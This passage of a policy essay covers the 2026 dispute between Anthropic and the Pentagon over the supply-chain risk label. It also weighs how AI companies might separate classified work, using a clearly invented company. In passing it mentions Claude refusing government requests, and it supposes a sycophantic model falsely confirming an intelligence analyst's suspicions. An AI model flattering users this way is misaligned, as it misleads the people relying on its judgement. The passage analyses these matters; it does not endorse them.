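The terms varied too. One agreement called for respect for constitutional rights and for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously on a mission, according to a person cited in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). Michael said that guardrails were negotiable but had to be consistent with the government's own. The Pentagon was therefore willing to accept some written limits, at least where they matched rules it already accepted.

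Michael also concluded from the break that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, whoever made it, because another company might overtake the supplier at any time, he said in September. By then the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Claude, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The work on Maven, a military data system from the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael, who had reason to praise the replacements, said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

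### Anthropic's lawsuits and its position in December 2026

The government used two laws to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company challenged the label in two courts on March 9, with mixed results so far.

In San Francisco, Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law in her case, which Congress passed over fears of sabotage in military computer systems, defines the risk as an "adversary" interfering with them. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude once it was running on a military network. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining claim was that officials could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of its criticism in the press. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a hearing. She also wrote that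 the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which in April refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The court thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing how the military gets its AI during a war. In the San Francisco case, Lin had issued a preliminary order in March that stopped the administration from enforcing its ban on Claude. According to MeriTalk, the two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies, while defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

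On September 25 the appeals court upheld the second label by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that the government had to show malice, but the court disagreed. It thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court also pointed to cases in which Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic had since resolved them. The first reason would apply to any company that supplies an AI model, so the ruling gives the Pentagon a good deal of power over its current suppliers as well.

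The law firm observed that the government had to win only once. Contractors that use Claude in government work still face legal risk, regardless of Lin's decision. Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

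Relations have not improved much. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. These exclusions are broader than the two restrictions Lin described, and Michael may have been thinking of Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities.

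The rest of the government has been friendlier. Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and by spring the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using it. In December Anthropic opened its latest version, Claude Mythos 5.2, to approved cybersecurity teams in the US public sector through Amazon's cloud region for government customers. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that these teams may also use it for work under American arms-export rules, which can be sensitive without being classified.

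### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is the democratic one that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and nobody elects the managers of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote after the April ruling that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* quotes an unnamed Pentagon official as saying the military would not let a supplier insert itself into the chain of command. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of something vital keeps control over its lawful uses.

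Anthropic's terms could also affect contractors that had never negotiated with it, because Claude was part of other companies' products. Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, and that it was a risk to the supply chain if they could not use Claude for their work.

Anthropic accepted much of this argument. Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned one, but Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, a company that sells on limited terms has no veto over military policy. That answer became more convincing once Claude was no longer the only model on classified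 networks.

It is harder to say what "elected government" means. Congress writes the laws and the courts interpret them, but on a classified network the executive's own officials decide, usually in private, whether a use is lawful. Amodei gave the example of commercial data. An agency may be able to buy records about Americans that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. If Congress outlawed this, "all lawful uses" would exclude it and Anthropic would have much less need for its own clause. Until then, the executive can use every gap in the law under the Pentagon's position, whereas Anthropic's position would have a company fill some of those gaps according to its own judgement.

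Former secretaries of the military services and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

Companies that accept all lawful uses can leave judgments about military policy to the people whose job it is to make them. OpenAI said the people defending the country should have the best tools, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have made similar statements. The companies' responsibility then depends on how the government interprets the law, and a later administration might interpret it differently.

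Companies that accept classified work with limits have to trust the customer to observe them. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the companies' "red lines", because Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to help develop "autonomous systems", though that phrase could cover much besides weapons that choose their own targets. A contractual limit has some force even if the company can't monitor the work, because officials who ignore it break an agreement and risk a dispute if the breach becomes known. The Pentagon also fought hard over two clauses, which strongly suggests that they made a difference.

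Other people want the companies to refuse classified work. In the last week of April 2026, hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to do so. They did not want their AI used in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways", and they argued that because the work was secret, such uses might occur without their knowledge. Google went ahead with its agreement. Until 2025, Google had ruled out technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and OpenAI had banned military use until 2024.

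Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, took sick leave and holiday as a personal strike the day after Google announced the classified contract. She resigned in October. According to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), she had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, and came to object to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Other AI researchers also quit that autumn, but mostly because they feared that AI might one day turn against humanity. Liguori is an Italian citizen, and ordinary American clearances are open only to US citizens, so she could not have found out what Google's models were doing on the Pentagon's networks even if she had stayed and asked.

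Her letter to colleagues was about more than secrecy. She wrote that she no longer believed general-purpose AI would have a net positive effect on society, so openness about the military contracts would not have satisfied her.

The usual objection to refusing classified work is that another company will do it. For example, OpenAI signed on February 27, the same day Anthropic's talks failed. The Pentagon now has eight companies on its list and can lose one more without much trouble. Refusal would be more likely to work if several leading companies refused together, but so far the protests have come from their employees.

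## Whether the university arrangements suit an AI company

The Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April 2026 wanted something close to Stanford's 1969 rule. In their letter, quoted by The Next Web, they argued that Google could be certain of avoiding harmful uses only if it agreed to "reject any classified workloads". Stanford's faculty wanted to keep secrecy out of the university's own laboratories, but the Google employees worried about what their company's models would do on a network Google could not see.

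Writers looking for a precedent for AI companies have mostly chosen the nuclear weapons laboratories rather than the universities. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, compares the leading developers to private nuclear facilities and wants secrecy rules and clearances for the most dangerous models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* asks the Commerce Department to sponsor a new laboratory with the same legal form as Lincoln Laboratory.

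The Nation comes nearest to a comparison with 1969. It recalls that universities set up or enlarged off-campus centres after the Vietnam War to keep classified research away from "ordinary (and sometimes rowdy) campus life", and reports that the military now wants to return to campus for expertise in AI. This comparison is about universities, so whether Stanford's rule or Draper's independence would work at a company has to be argued from the cases, and the differences between universities and companies are large.

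### Where a company differs from a university

A university publishes its research unless it has a reason not to. An AI company starts with secrets, such as its training methods and its model's weights, the billions of numbers the model learns in training. In 2020, OpenAI described in detail how it trained GPT-3, but companies have since shared less. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, companies disclose most such information voluntarily and only in part, if at all. They may also use their newest models internally for months before releasing them. Stanford's rule against any research that requires secrecy would therefore stop an AI company from doing its main work.

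Trade secrets are less restrictive than government secrets, though. A company can show a trade secret to any employee, including a foreign one, and can publish it when it stops being valuable, whereas only the government can release classified information. An AI company could therefore adopt a narrower version of Stanford's rule that bars government secrecy from some of its research but still allows trade secrets.

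The model itself is harder to separate. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative and armed security officers brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to *The classified frontier* (2026). The laboratory's Venado supercomputer was on a classified network, so nobody could download the model onto it. This was the same leading model that OpenAI's other customers were using.

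Most of MIT's researchers had nothing to do with the Poseidon missile, but nearly everyone who trains or tests a general-purpose model contributes to whatever the military does with it. An engineer who improves the model's reasoning for schoolteachers has probably also improved it for military staff who choose targets. Keeping secret documents and cleared staff in another building doesn't separate the rest of a company's researchers from the military product.

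Keeping the secrets out of the commercial model is easier. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the system searches a closed library that holds only what the user may see and gives the model the relevant documents to answer from. The documents never become part of the model, so its developer can keep selling it to everyone else. Open and classified work were harder to separate at MIT, because the Instrumentation Laboratory's open Apollo programme used technology from its classified one.

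The Pentagon's plan to train models on secret data, described in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, would undo some of this. The company would then have helped make a version of its own model that most of its researchers could not examine.

Companies also have no equivalent of a faculty senate like Stanford's, which could pass a rule that bound the whole university. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders hold a share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Employees have their own class of stock, but it votes only on limited matters. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.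 On that reading, employees have some power, but they would need the founders' agreement to use it.

Employees at other companies have to rely on petitions and resignations. In 2018 about 4,000 Google workers signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, and at least 12 resigned. Google let the contract expire. The protest also led Google to pledge not to pursue weapons or surveillance technology, a pledge it reversed in 2025. Fortune (2026) contrasts this episode with the 2026 letter about classified work. More than 600 employees signed the letter, many of them from Google DeepMind, but it did not stop the contract. Common Dreams reports that the company said it was proud to support national security.

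Even senior staff may not be able to stop a contract. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a researcher's account of trying to change the company from inside, asks why Google had contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency if its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, cared so much and had so much leverage. It acknowledges that a chief scientist cannot constantly get his way by threatening to quit.

The company's incentives also differ because it has investors. MIT runs Lincoln for no fee, while a company's shareholders expect a profit. For now, though, government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*, whereas Lincoln accounts for 27 percent of MIT's. An AI company could afford to give up the contracts much more easily than MIT could give up Lincoln, but the government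 might punish it for doing so, which could hurt investors.

When Pennsylvania dropped its chemical weapons contracts in 1967, the Pentagon moved the work to another contractor. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* argues that the government should have treated Anthropic the same way, by cancelling its contract and using another supplier. The government instead chose the supply-chain label, and Anthropic has since warned investors that the government's view of the company could affect its commercial customers and partners. The government could go further, since the Constitution lets it take almost any private property, including a company's stock, if it pays just compensation (Porcaro, 2026, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*).

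CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that the Pentagon played a large part in developing earlier technologies such as microprocessors and the internet, while private firms have driven frontier AI. MIT and Stanford could hand over laboratories that military money had built. The military did not build the AI companies, so it has had to bargain for their models or compel the companies to supply them. This difference probably matters most for a company that wants to refuse classified work.

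### What carries over from the campuses

AI companies share some of the universities' problems. The clearest is that many of the people who do the work are foreign nationals and so can't get security clearances. AI companies hire around the world, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*, reports that Anthropic told investors that limits on immigration could hurt its ability to recruit and keep staff.

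In June 2026 the government showed that it could exclude foreigners from a commercial product as well, when a Commerce Department order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two of its newest models. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such an order can reach any internal tool or automated agent that sends requests to the restricted model, so a foreign engineer might break the rules by using an ordinary coding assistant. The order was later lifted, but separating secret work from open work would not have protected Anthropic's staff from it.

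Secrecy also reduces outside criticism. In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Wildeford noted in February that much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon took place in classified settings, and the public had to rely on a mixture of facts and leaks from both sides. In the CNAS essay *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), the former White House official Anne Neuberger accepts that some secrecy is necessary but wants the government to publish enough for an informed citizen to judge whether its uses of AI fit the Constitution.

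Universities protected theses from secrecy above all, because a student who cannot publish one loses years of work. At an AI company, safety research probably needs this protection most, meaning work on how models fail, whether they deceive their users and how to test them. Rival companies can use the published findings, and outsiders can check them. The company also loses less by publishing them than by publishing its training methods. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* opposed the Pentagon's threats partly because Anthropic was likely to do much of the research on keeping advanced AI under control.

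Some safety findings are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way of getting past a model's safeguards. Stanford's rule lets sponsors ask for a delay of up to 90 days but does not let them suppress a result. An AI company could similarly hold back a finding until it had fixed the problem and then publish it. It would need a longer exception for anything that would help someone build a weapon.

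### The five arrangements at an invented company

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains one general-purpose model and sells it mainly to businesses. All its numbers are invented:

- It employs 4,000 people, of whom 1,200 are foreign nationals and cannot get ordinary clearances.
- Of the 2,800 American citizens, 200 hold clearances.
- It has 150 safety researchers, 10 of them cleared.
- It publishes 100 safety papers a year, each with six authors.
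- Government work brings in 1 percent of its revenue.

| Arrangement | Who knows about the secret work | Who can publish | Who can refuse a project | Who answers for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The 200 cleared staff, each for their own projects | Everyone, but the government may review papers with a cleared author | Larkfield's managers | The government as user and Larkfield as supplier |
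| Ban | Nobody at Larkfield | Everyone, under Larkfield's own rules | Larkfield, which has refused in advance | The government and whichever company supplies it instead |
| Convert | The cleared staff who stay on approved projects | Everyone, with fewer papers under review | A panel that judges each project's purpose | Larkfield for the projects it approves, and the government for other uses |
| Divest | The staff of the new company | Everyone at Larkfield; staff of the new company only after review | The new company's board | The new company and the government |
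| Keep at a distance | The staff of a subsidiary and a few cleared people at the parent | Everyone at the parent who does not work with the subsidiary | The subsidiary's board and Larkfield as its owner | Larkfield, through the subsidiary it owns, and the government |

If Larkfield allows secret work in its ordinary offices, the 10 cleared safety researchers can monitor it, but their presence brings government review into the open research. MIT's 2002 committee listed such review among the drawbacks of mixing secret and open work. Suppose the government reviews every paper with a cleared author, and each paper has six authors drawn at random from the 150 researchers. The chance that a paper has no cleared author is 140/150 × 139/149 × 138/148 × 137/147 × 136/146 × 135/145, or about 0.66, so about 34 of the 100 papers would need review.

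Clearing more of the safety researchers improves supervision of the secret work but puts more papers under review. The number under review rises to about 58 with 20 researchers cleared and about 92 with 50 cleared. These are upper limits, because researchers work in groups and officials would mostly want to see papers close to the secret subject. Even so, a company could not clear most of its safety researchers and still expect to publish freely.

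Clearing them also takes an average of 243 days, or eight months, according to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. Larkfield may have replaced its model by then.

A ban is the easiest arrangement for Larkfield's staff to understand. It directly costs the company 1 percent of its revenue, though the government could threaten the rest. It also has a gap like the one Frederick Terman found at Harvard, where professors could do work elsewhere that the university refused to allow on campus. Larkfield might sell its model to a software contractor that installs it on a classified network. Claude first reached the Pentagon's classified networks in much the same way, through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services. The ban would have to cover resale to work. A company that publishes its weights for anyone to download could not enforce a ban.

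Conversion failed at MIT partly because the university could not find enough civilian money to replace the Pentagon's. Larkfield has more commercial work than government work, so it could move 120 of its cleared staff to commercial projects and keep 80 on defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws in military software. Judging a project's purpose would be even harder for Larkfield than it was for MIT's review panel, because finding a flaw to repair takes the same skill as finding one to attack. In May the Pentagon's Emil Michael praised Anthropic's Mythos model for "finding cyber vulnerabilities and patching them", Freedom Bunker reports. Larkfield can control what its 80 people do, but it can't control how the government uses the copy of the model it has already delivered unless the contract limits that use and the government complies.

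Divestiture suits Larkfield worst. When the Draper Laboratory left MIT, it took the engineers who designed its guidance systems. Larkfield's 200 cleared staff would know how to install and adapt the model, but Larkfield would keep the people and computers needed to train its successor. Training a leading model can cost close to $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. A new company with a single copy of the current model would fall behind within months. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard argues that some military uses can tolerate an older model but that others, such as cyberwarfare, need the best one available.

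Larkfield would therefore have to license each new model to the company it had just given up. If it charged a royalty, it would profit from the secret work, as Stanford did from SRI's. It could add conditions to the licence, but these would resemble the covenants Stanford's trustees rejected, and Larkfield would have to enforce them on contracts it could not read.

The licence would at least give Larkfield a power that MIT lost in 1973, because Larkfield could refuse to supply the next model. But the more control Larkfield keeps over its former unit, the more easily the Pentagon could call Larkfield a risk. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that label on Anthropic partly because the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

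A subsidiary can keep receiving Larkfield's new models without a licence between separate owners. Larkfield's other 3,800 employees could work without clearances, and its directors could formally exclude themselves from the subsidiary's secrets. But Larkfield would have to decide where to put the 10 cleared safety researchers. If they moved to the subsidiary and stopped writing papers with their old colleagues, almost no open papers would need government review, but the 140 researchers left at the parent would know nothing about the secret work. If the 10 kept working on both sides, the 34 papers might need review again.

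### The public-sector units that already exist

Some companies already have units that look like Larkfield's subsidiary. Google Public Sector, a subsidiary of Google LLC that sells Google's cloud services to governments, has its own board, engineers, sales staff and security operations, according to ITPro's *Google aims to court US public sector with new division*. Its job advertisements on ClearanceJobs call for American citizenship and often a Top Secret clearance. One advertisement, *Multidisciplinary Program Security Officer, Public Sector*, is for a post that involves running security for "multiple large-scale classified agreements".

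Of the five arrangements, this is closest to keeping secret work at a distance, as MIT does with Lincoln. Most of Lincoln's advisory board has a defence background, and Government Technology reports that Google's board includes a retired commander of US Special Operations Command and a former Secretary of the Air Force. But Lincoln's board reviews the direction of the laboratory's programmes for MIT's provost, while Google Cloud describes the unit's board as a "feedback channel" for its products and services. A board with that purpose can tell Google what its customers need, but it has little reason to ask whether Google should be doing the work.

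The subsidiary also depends on Google for its models, so the researchers who make them are still connected to the military contracts. Reported terms of Google's 2026 agreement give the company no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and require it to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Many of the people who objected worked at Google DeepMind, which is outside the subsidiary. They were worried about how a model they had helped to build would be used, and a separate board for the sales subsidiary did not address that concern.

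Google has also moved the secret work further away by letting agencies run the system themselves. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* describes equipment, cut off from outside networks, that intelligence and defence agencies can host and manage. This protects the government's secrets, and it leaves Google knowing less about what happens to its products than MIT knows about Lincoln.

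OpenAI's arrangement is closer to allowing secret work. Its 2025 Pentagon contract belongs to OpenAI Public Sector LLC and, according to HigherGov, has been extended to June 2027. But having a separate legal name does not keep the staff apart, and OpenAI plans to send its own engineers to military headquarters. When it announced the programme, OpenAI said that every use had to follow its usage policies. The terms have since become harder to judge because the government blacked out the contract's oversight section.

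Anthropic's deal with Palantir and Amazon most resembles Harvard's old policy of letting professors do secret research elsewhere. Anthropic trained the model, while the other two companies ran the secure software and servers. Cloud companies are making similar deals. *Leidos, CoreWeave Team Up on Secure AI for National Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CoreWeave has joined with Leidos, a large defence contractor, to supply AI computing to intelligence and defence agencies. Working through a contractor lets an AI company employ fewer people with security clearances, but it also puts another organisation between the company and the people who use its model.

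The national laboratories use another arrangement: the government owns the site and an outside organisation supplies the managers and staff. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project, when the government asked the University of California to run what became Los Alamos. An AI company could operate such a site, but it would have a conflict of interest if it advised the government on which models to buy. The Draper Laboratory's board rejected a sale to a defence contractor for a similar reason. Los Alamos avoids the conflict by running OpenAI's models with its own staff.

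### The case for a separate unit

The best argument for separation is that it protects people and papers unconnected to secret work. Larkfield has 1,200 employees who cannot be cleared and another 2,600 who have no clearance. If it ran secret projects throughout the company, it would have to lock rooms, restrict its computer systems and decide who could attend each meeting. A separate unit limits those rules to 200 people. It also lets the safety researchers outside the unit publish without asking the Pentagon, as Stanford's openness rule does for its scholars.

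Separation would also help employees who want to avoid military work. Larkfield could promise that nobody would have to join the unit or lose promotion for refusing. A similar promise at SRI did not protect the physicist who disputed it, so Larkfield would need someone outside the unit to enforce its promise. The promise would still satisfy only some of these employees. The engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, for example, would probably still have objected to the contracts.

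Security is another reason for a clear boundary. CSIS warns that when companies develop AI close to nuclear weapons work, a foreign attempt to steal commercial secrets could look like spying on nuclear systems, and the government might respond far more strongly than it otherwise would. A boundary would make that mistake less likely. It might also ease suspicion abroad a little. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that if the United States treats advanced AI only as something to deny China, Beijing will see every tie between an American AI company and the government as evidence of containment. But a separate unit would offer little reassurance as long as it used the parent company's newest model.

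### The case against, and some replies

The strongest objection is that separation would hide the secret work from the people who best understand how the model fails. Neuberger gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answers to please the user. Such a model could falsely confirm an intelligence analyst's suspicions about someone, and an officer without technical training might not recognise the problem. She thinks Anthropic was wrong to ask for limits beyond the law, but she wants the companies' experts to have a lasting role in advising the military on what its AI can and can't do. A unit with its own staff and board and a single customer could make that harder. If Larkfield's 140 uncleared safety researchers never hear about a failure on a classified network, they can't correct it in the next model.

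A defender of separation can answer that these researchers would be no better informed without it. Anthropic had no separate subsidiary between its researchers and its Claude contract, yet it could not see how the military used the model. A company that wants to see more has to negotiate that right in the contract. One way is to send its own engineers, as OpenAI did. Padmanabhan (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes deal with US Department of War* that OpenAI also promised its own technical safeguards.

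But engineers who see a failure on a classified network may not be able to describe it to colleagues without clearances, even within the same company. Larkfield could therefore ask for a right to report failures without the secret details. If the model kept agreeing with whatever an analyst suggested, the unit could report that, and the uncleared researchers could try to reproduce the fault with invented documents. The Pentagon plans to test training on commercial satellite images before using secret data, which assumes that open material can stand in for classified material, at least for some purposes. Officials could still refuse to release a report, and some failures might depend on details that nobody could disguise.

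A second objection is that a unit that depends on contracts for its income, as SRI did, will rarely refuse one. Larkfield could reply that it still owns the subsidiary and can remove its directors, so it keeps powers that Stanford gave up. Those powers are useful only if somebody at the parent knows enough to use them. MIT keeps a small group of cleared officials for that purpose, but they mostly judge the quality of Lincoln's work. Larkfield would therefore need at least one cleared person whose job was to ask whether a project should go ahead and who did not depend on the unit for promotion. Even then, Larkfield could review only what the government chose to tell it about a project.

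Outsiders with security clearances could do part of this work. The proposed National AI Laboratory would help the Commerce Department make AI systems more reliable, and people at such a laboratory could in principle inspect military uses that a supplier cannot see. Unlike Larkfield's staff, they would have no product to sell. But the Pentagon would have to admit them, and the proposal is about the Commerce Department's work, not the Pentagon's.

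Arnold, by contrast, would put the most advanced models, the methods for building them and the people who work on them under state secrecy, because he fears that Chinese spies will steal the models. He would leave most AI unregulated. If Larkfield's main model fell into his highest category, the company's 1,200 foreign employees would probably lose access to its central work. A separate unit for secret work would not prevent this, because everyone at Larkfield builds the model that would be secret.

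His worry about theft is serious. AI Frontiers argues that an adversary could gain far more by stealing an unreleased model than by waiting to copy a public one. But a company can guard its weights without classifying its research. A 2024 framework from the research organisation RAND grades AI developers' security on five levels, from protection against amateur hackers to measures comparable to those guarding nuclear weapons. Larkfield could move up those levels and keep publishing its safety papers, although the strictest staff vetting would still affect its foreign researchers most.
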